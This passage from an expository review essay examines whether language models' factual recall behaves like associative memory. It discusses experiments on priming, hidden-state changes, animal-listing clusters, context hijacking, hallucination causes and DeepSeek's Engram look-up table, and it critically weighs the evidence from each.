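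Michaelov and colleagues call this an analogue of spreading activation. But related words tend to occur together, so any system that predicts text well should give a higher probability to "incorrect" than to "lonely" here, however its memory works. GPT-2 was also trained on about ten times as much text as the older network.

Repeating a word can also prime it. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 40 people classified words as living or nonliving. They were faster when a word was repeated, but the benefit faded as more words came in between. The number of words in between made no difference in base models, which have learned only to predict text. It did matter in models trained further to follow instructions, but repetition made some of these models perform worse, which never happened in people. Further training can therefore introduce fading, so the transformer's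 design alone does not determine whether it occurs.

### What pairing does to hidden states

Associative theories also predict that two items' representations will become more alike if learning the pair strengthens the features they share. Some findings from the hippocampus suggest that the brain instead makes the representations of similar memories less alike, to avoid confusing them. A third hypothesis tries to reconcile these views by proposing that only moderately similar items become less alike.

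Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, tested these ideas on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated an arbitrary pair of tokens, $x$ and $y$, many times in a prompt, until the model reliably predicted $y$ after $x$. They then measured how much the similarity of the two hidden states in the last layer had changed since the first repetition:

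$$\Delta S_r=\cos(h_{x_r},h_{y_r})-\cos(h_{x_1},h_{y_1})$$

Once accuracy had levelled off, pairs with an initial similarity below about 0.5 had moved closer together, pairs between 0.55 and 0.75 had moved apart, and pairs above 0.75 had barely changed on average. The third hypothesis predicts this pattern.

The researchers then measured competition from the rest of the vocabulary by how closely the hidden state of $y$ after $x$ resembled those of 1,000 other tokens in the same place. With more competition, dissimilar pairs moved together less and moderately similar pairs moved apart more. The most similar pairs, which had seemed stable on average, also moved apart when competition was high.

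So associated tokens don't simply become more alike, and in this respect the models resemble at least some recordings from the brain. Using the last layer may explain part of the result. There, the hidden state of $x$ has to favour $y$ as the next token and the hidden state of $y$ has to favour $x$, so the two states need to differ. The experiment also doesn't change any weights, so it can't show how training alters stored associations.

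### Listing animals

When people name as many animals as they can, they tend to name them in clusters, such as several farm animals followed by several sea animals. One theory is that people leave a cluster when examples become hard to find, much as a foraging animal leaves a berry patch when the berries run low. This test is more relevant to stored knowledge than the others because the prompt doesn't supply the animals.

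Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, gave the task to five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and ran each 100 times. They counted a switch to a new cluster whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. The models gave lower probabilities to animals that began a new cluster, much as people take longer to produce them.

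To see which animals were active before the model named them, the researchers used the Jacobian lens. This method estimates how a hidden state $h$ in a middle layer would affect the final layer, and from that how strongly it favours each word $w$:

$$\text{activation of } w = u_w\cdot (J_L h)$$

Here $J_L$ is a matrix that carries changes in layer $L$ forward to the final layer, and $u_w$ is the vector the model uses to score $w$ as an output. The lens can detect words that the model doesn't go on to produce. For example, when a model is about to name the fourth planet from the sun, "red" may be active as well as "Mars". A lens was available for four of the five models.

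Leckie and colleagues took the 25 most active words at each step and counted the animals from the current category that the model hadn't yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch categories. In the middle layers, the correlations were between −0.33 and −0.41.

A category also runs low because the model has already named most of its members. The researchers therefore checked whether the count of active animals predicted switches better than the number of animals not yet named in the whole category. The active count was the better predictor at most depths in Gemma 2 9B, only in the last fifth of the layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and at no depth in Qwen2.5 7B. The evidence that running out of *active* animals causes a switch is therefore strong for only one model.

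The lens also detected labels for categories, such as "water" and "Africa". A label became more active as the model approached a switch into its category, and peaked at the switch. Labels for other categories also became more active beforehand, though less so, and then dropped sharply. Leckie and colleagues suggest that the categories compete until one wins. This resembles a semantic network, in which activating "sea animal" would make "shark" easier to reach.

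They then tested these signals by adding vectors to the hidden states. A vector built from the animals in a target category made Gemma 2 9B name one of those animals next in up to 68% of trials. This worked best at layer 40 of 42, where the vector may do little more than make those words more likely. A vector built from the category label alone worked in up to 45% of trials, at layer 32. This result is more informative because the label isn't one of the answers.

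The researchers also found a direction that marked an upcoming switch to any category. Pushing Gemma 2 9B along it at layer 26 raised the rate of switching from 29% to 70%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 7%. Random changes of the same size had less effect. But in the published example of a list with few switches, the model repeatedly named goats, cows and pigs, so the intervention seems to have disrupted its memory of what it had already listed.

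These interventions show that category information inside the models affects which animal comes next, something their answers alone could not show. The interventions don't show why it has this effect. Lists of animals in ordinary text are often grouped by kind, so a model could have learned to imitate that order. Foraging is also only one possible explanation of the human pattern. *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval* (2025) discusses evidence that a random walk through a semantic network produces similar clusters and switches, without any decision to leave a patch.

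### Interference among stored facts

A few other studies test what models learned in training. Roberts and colleagues listed half of the members of a category in a prompt and asked whether a particular member was on the list. When the member was missing, Mistral and SOLAR were less sure of its absence if it was typical of the category, as a robin is of birds. The four other models they tested showed no significant effect. Mistral and SOLAR must have learned from their training text which members are typical. The researchers regard the result as another form of the fan effect, since a typical bird shares features with many other birds.

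Barman and colleagues looked for interference in answers to 14,267 factual questions, with no list in the prompt. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered all the questions that had fewer than 50 near neighbours in meaning, 25.7% of those with 50 to 200, and 11.3% of those with more than 1,000. This is consistent with an associative memory, which should get worse as its keys become more crowded. But crowded regions may also contain more obscure subjects, such as minor film directors, that a model would know little about anyway.

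Training a model on a new fact gives a cleaner test, because researchers can compare its answers before and after. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learned the false statement that mammals appeared 79 million years ago. Afterwards it also used 79 for mammals' running speed, travel distance and amount of DNA. Ordinary facts and jumbled ones spread much less. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports that the best predictor of this spread was the probability the model gave to the key word before training, with a threshold at about one in a thousand.

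As with ROME's edit to Prince's siblings, the model returns the new value for the right subject but the wrong relation. A semantic network with labelled links would keep the date when mammals appeared separate from their running speed, so the training seems to have added something more like a bare association between "mammals" and "79".

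## What the description predicts and what it leaves out

Training a model on a false fact can cause errors in its other answers, and a prompt can make a wrong answer more likely without changing any weights. If the associative description can predict when these errors occur, it passes the test of predicting new behaviour. It also has to guide engineers and do better than a rival description.

### Misleading words in the prompt

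Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, gave four open models the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and all four completed it with "Paris". When the researchers put the true sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" before the prompt, GPT-2 and Gemma 2B gave "Chicago" instead. A version of Gemma trained to follow instructions did the same after a further sentence about the Chicago river, and LLaMA 2 7B did so after eight repetitions of the denial. Jiang and colleagues call this context hijacking.

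They repeated the test on CounterFact, a set of facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. When the false answer was Guam, for example, they added "Do not think of Guam" before the prompt. This increased the share of facts for which a model preferred the false answer, and repeating the sentence up to five times increased it further.

The associative view predicts these errors. If each word in a prompt is a cue for whatever the model has linked to it, then "Chicago" is a cue for Chicago even after "not". A model could also make the error by copying, since induction heads repeat words from the prompt. But related words also caused errors. For example, mentioning France could make a model prefer the false answer "French", which wasn't in the prompt. The models may instead have learned that a text that keeps mentioning Chicago is probably about Chicago, which any good predictor of text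 could learn, whatever kind of memory it had.

To explain how a transformer could make such errors, Jiang and colleagues designed a task for a one-layer model. Each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as being French and being a capital. The prompt contains tokens that share most of their concepts with the answer, and the model has to name the answer. In their solution, attention averages the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, and the value matrix stores the associations:

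$$W_V=\sum_t e_t\Big(\sum_{t'\in N(t)}e_{t'}\Big)^{\!\top}$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, and $N(t)$ contains the tokens that differ from $t$ in exactly one concept. If the embeddings are at right angles, each answer's score is the fraction of the prompt's tokens that are its neighbours. If six of a prompt's ten tokens are neighbours of "Paris" and the other four are neighbours of "Chicago", "Paris" scores 0.6 and "Chicago" scores 0.4. Adding five more neighbours of "Chicago" to the prompt reverses the scores.

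Trained models came close to this solution. Replacing their value matrix with the constructed one hardly reduced their accuracy. But the one-layer model ignores word order, so it can't represent what a "not" applies to. It shows how hijacking can occur but doesn't explain how a model with dozens of layers avoids it. All four models are far weaker than today's, yet the instruction-trained Gemma already took some account of "not".

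### Context as a gate

Context usually helps a model, and a theory of recall should explain that as well. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, extended the modern Hopfield network for this purpose. Each stored pattern $\zeta_\mu$ has a gate $s_\mu$, which the context raises or lowers before and during recall. The pattern's score is

$$r_\mu=\zeta_\mu\cdot q+\lambda s_\mu$$

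where $q$ is the query and $\lambda$ sets the influence of context. Let $\Delta_{\text{query}}$ be the target's lead over its closest competitor in similarity to the query, and $\Delta_{\text{gate}}$ its lead in gate value. With $N$ stored patterns, the network recalls the target with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ if

$$\Delta_{\text{query}}+\lambda\,\Delta_{\text{gate}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{(1-\epsilon)(N-1)}{\epsilon}$$

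For 1,000 patterns, an inverse temperature $\beta$ of 1 and a probability of 90%, the right-hand side is about 9.1. A query lead of 6 isn't enough to guarantee recall, but a context that adds 3.1 brings the total up to the threshold. A context that favours a competitor lowers the total, so the same formula covers both helpful examples and hijacking.

To test this on Llama 3 8B, the researchers treated the vectors that score output tokens as the stored patterns. They ran the model on questions with and without worked examples in the prompt, and averaged the difference in hidden states to get one context vector. They added this vector to the hidden state for a question without examples. When the task was to classify sentences as positive or negative, the sum produced the right answer up to 86% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full prompt. In a test of factual recall, a context vector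 made from correct pairs favoured the right answer, and one made from wrong pairs shifted probability to other answers.

This supports the additive part of the theory, but 86% is the best result from a search over many layers and values of $\lambda$. Choraria and colleagues also left out the theory's more distinctive parts, in which the gates of similar patterns inhibit each other and the retrieved item feeds back to the gates. They only added a vector to a hidden state, which other researchers had already done to steer models without any theory of memory.

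### When a strong association beats a known fact

People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls the corresponding error in a language model a semantic illusion. The model gives a false answer although it can answer an equivalent question correctly. The paper calls the error confabulation when the model lacks the knowledge altogether.

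The best evidence that associations cause the first kind of error comes from Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. In their opening example, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The prompt says that the musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model chooses Clapton anyway. Tong and colleagues suggest that the record label is linked more strongly to Clapton in the training data. They describe the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the result of a competition between keys $k$:

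$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,k)$$

If each key reliably retrieves its own answer, the key with the greater weight decides which answer the model gives.

The researchers tested this on questions about pairs of scientists. They neutralised one keyword at a time, such as the name of an award, by replacing its embedding with an average one. This changed the model's preference between the two scientists considerably, but by about as much when its answer had been right as when it had been wrong. The keywords' associations with one scientist or the other were also about equally strong in both cases. A strong association therefore causes an error only when it outweighs the evidence for the right answer.

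Their training experiment is more convincing because it manipulates the supposed cause. They invented 50 pairs of people, with each pair sharing four facts, and trained three models further while varying how often one of those facts appeared with each person. Since the fact was true of both people, its frequency was no reason to choose either. Yet as the imbalance grew from zero to its maximum, the measured preference for the person who appeared with the fact more often rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in a Qwen model, from 0.00 to 0.06 in a Llama model and from 0.01 to 0.56 in a Mistral model.

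Tong and colleagues also built an error detector. It removes the most influential keyword and measures what happens to the answer. If the original answer was wrong, the right one should now recover, whereas if it was right, the model should just become unsure. The table gives the detector's accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, measured as the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one (0.5 is guessing). It also shows how the researchers classified the errors on each test, apart from a small remainder:

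| | Scientists | Scientists, known facts only | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting association | 35% | 57% | 11% | 47% |
| Missing knowledge | 43% | 15% | 37% | 21% |
| Wrong knowledge | 5% | 0% | 48% | 7% |
| Unstable reasoning | 15% | 26% | 2% | 20% |
| Detector's accuracy | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The detector did better on questions about scientists when the model knew the relevant facts, as the theory predicts. But it did best on trivia, where distracting associations caused only 11% of the errors, and worst on mathematics, where they caused 47%. Tong and colleagues suggest that in mathematics the interference is spread over many steps. That doesn't explain the trivia result, so the detector must also be responding to something other than misleading associations. The rules for classifying errors differed between tests, so the percentages are only roughly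 comparable.

Other studies find that associations explain a minority of false answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual prompts, and it completed 3,506 correctly. For each error, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted the error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. An example is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Only 1,406 of the 8,787 errors, or 16%, met this standard. The standard is strict, since many correct answers would also fall below that average.

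Inside the model, the associated errors looked much like correct recall, so detectors that read hidden states struggled to tell the two apart. The associative view would predict this if one recall process produces both. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) measured associations by how often names occur together. In 20% to 40% of errors, the model's answer occurred with the question's subject more often than the right answer did.

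Most of the remaining errors seem to involve facts the model doesn't know. Asked where an obscure person such as Brenda Johnston was born, it may say Portland. The model has no stored birthplace for a stronger association to override. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess in such cases because training and benchmarks reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Association may help explain why the model says "Portland" rather than another city, but it doesn't explain why the model answers at all.

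### DeepSeek's look-up table

Engineers can test the associative description by building a memory into a model. In January 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University introduced Engram, which adds a large look-up table to a transformer. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that standard transformers have no efficient way to look up fixed knowledge and so have to "simulate retrieval through computation".

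Engram first merges variants of the same word, such as "Apple" and "apple". At each position, it then takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. A fixed formula called a hash converts each short sequence, or n-gram, into a row number, and the model fetches the vector stored in that row. Different sequences can get the same row number, so Engram uses several hashes and joins the vectors they return into one vector $e_t$.

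The same phrase always returns the same vector, whether or not it suits the context. The model therefore compares the vector with the current hidden state $h_t$ to decide how much of it to use:

$$\alpha_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat h_t\cdot\hat k_t}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad k_t=W_Ke_t,\qquad \text{output}=\alpha_t W_Ve_t$$

The hats mark vectors rescaled to a standard size, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. In a trained model, this gate opened at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Engram is only partly an associative memory because it finds each row by number, as ordinary computer memory does, and changing one word leads to an unrelated row. It compares content only after it has fetched the vector.

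The comparison model was a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. The researchers kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, and varied how they split the parameters that any one token leaves unused between the table and the experts. Performance was best when the table got 20% to 25% of these parameters. Giving it much more made the model worse, since stored vectors can't replace computation.

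They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from, and the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. These are some of their scores:

| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
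| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The last row shows results after further training on long texts. Surprisingly, the table helped more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table frees the early layers for other work. An earlier study had found that a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to a representation of Diana, Princess of Wales. With Engram, the hidden states in layer 5 most resembled those in about layer 12 of the comparison model. When the researchers tried one table at different depths of a smaller model, it worked best at the second layer.

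This is good evidence that ordinary transformers spend early layers assembling names and familiar phrases, but weaker evidence that this work only imitates a look-up table. A model that builds a representation from the parts of a name can also do so for a name it has never seen, whereas Engram maps an unseen phrase to a row that was trained on something else or not trained at all.

Some of the gains may also have nothing to do with stored knowledge. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's existing embeddings for the last few tokens and added the result to its hidden states wherever the two were similar. This required no training or new table, yet it raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points in six small models, though the gain on PopQA never exceeded 0.3 points. Part of Engram's benefit could therefore come from giving later layers easier access to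 nearby words.

Switching off the table in a trained Engram model reduced its TriviaQA score to 29% of the original, but its score on one reading test only fell to 93%. So this model relied on its table for facts. This doesn't show that an ordinary model contains anything similar, because training a model with a table favors storing facts there.

### Whether the description excludes anything

Zhong and colleagues describe any associative memory by how it adds new pairs and how it reads out an answer. Their framework covers attention and feed-forward layers, as well as linear attention and DeltaNet, which engineers designed as alternatives to standard attention. Knowing that a model is an associative memory therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is a transformer. The label also fits models with random weights, and it doesn't rule out computing over structured representations, as Brösamle's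 proof about exact-match attention shows.

A defender can reply that the framework makes it possible to calculate how these designs differ. If $\kappa(k,q)$ is the strength with which key $k$ responds to query $q$, then for $N$ random pairs the ratio of noise to signal is

$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}}=N\,\frac{\mathbb E\big[\kappa(k_j,k_i)^2\big]}{\kappa(k_i,k_i)^2}$$

This ratio explains why linear attention has a much smaller capacity than standard attention, and therefore why it is weak at retrieving details from a long prompt. It also gives a capacity for feed-forward layers, which set negative matches to zero. Doing so only doubles the capacity of linear attention, from 64 pairs to 128 for keys of length 64.

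This answers the objection for the design of single layers but is less successful for facts in trained models. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) shows that limited capacity leads to false answers if recall is treated as deciding whether a statement belongs to a list of known facts. A model that makes the best use of too little space will assign high confidence to some statements that aren't on the list. That argument applies to any limited store, including one that doesn't retrieve by resemblance, so it gives no special support to the associative view.

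Predictions about interference can also fail. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that common facts displace rarer ones more often as the gap in popularity grows, as expected of competing associations. But the error rate also rises with the logarithm of the model's size. Under a simple capacity theory it should fall, because a larger memory should have more room to keep facts apart. Something else about how large models learn must outweigh the extra room.

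### Comparison with circuits and features

The main alternative is to trace a particular computation through a model's features and attention heads, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Cheang and colleagues used a simple description of this kind, the account of factual recall from the 2023 blocking experiments. It predicts at which layers blocking attention to "Barack Obama" should change the answer, whereas the statement that the model recalls Chicago by association does not.

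However, Tong and colleagues wouldn't have learned from a circuit for one prompt that pairing a fact with one person more often would change the answers to later questions. Circuits also take a lot of work to find, and attempts to trace them often fail. The associative description covers many more cases, but in less detail.

The two approaches can also suggest different explanations of the same error. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups a model's features by function and compares true with false answers. When the model answered wrongly, its retrieval features were still active, but some of them were less coordinated with each other. The paper concludes that in such errors the model fails to coordinate retrieval with understanding the context and checking the answer. Weaker coordination doesn't by itself show what caused an error, but describing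 the model in terms of cues and associations wouldn't have led anyone to look for it.

### When a description names a cause

A description can predict a model's answers without identifying what inside the model produces them. Budding (2025) discusses this problem in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Suppose a network always completes prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It might have memorised each prompt separately, or a single internal structure might produce all the answers. Davies calls such a structure a causal common factor, and on his account only a network that has one tacitly knows where the tower is.

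One network stores common factors and the other memorises each pair. Both give the same answers, so a researcher has to change what they store to tell them apart. Changing a common factor should change every answer that depends on it and no others, while changing a memorised pair should change only that pair's answer.

Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet this standard because they represent a word slightly differently in each context, so no fixed property could send all prompts about one thing through the same process. Budding replies that the representations only need to be similar, and that a language model's embeddings provide this similarity. Budding's evidence of common factors is that ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts and mostly left other facts unchanged.

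Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and later editing results have weakened it, since a successful edit doesn't show where the original answer came from.

By this standard, the associative description identifies a cause in only some of the work above. Jiang and colleagues replaced a trained value matrix with one made of associations, and their small model kept working. Choraria and colleagues showed that a formula for calculating scores from saved hidden states can reproduce many of Llama's answers, but not that Llama uses the formula. Tong and colleagues' training experiment shows that frequent pairing causes a preference, but not where the model stores that preference.

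Engram's engineers know where the stored vectors are because they added the table that holds them. But a row in that table isn't a common factor for a fact. Changing the row for "Eiffel Tower" could affect every prompt that contains those words, but it wouldn't directly affect a prompt that refers to "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair".
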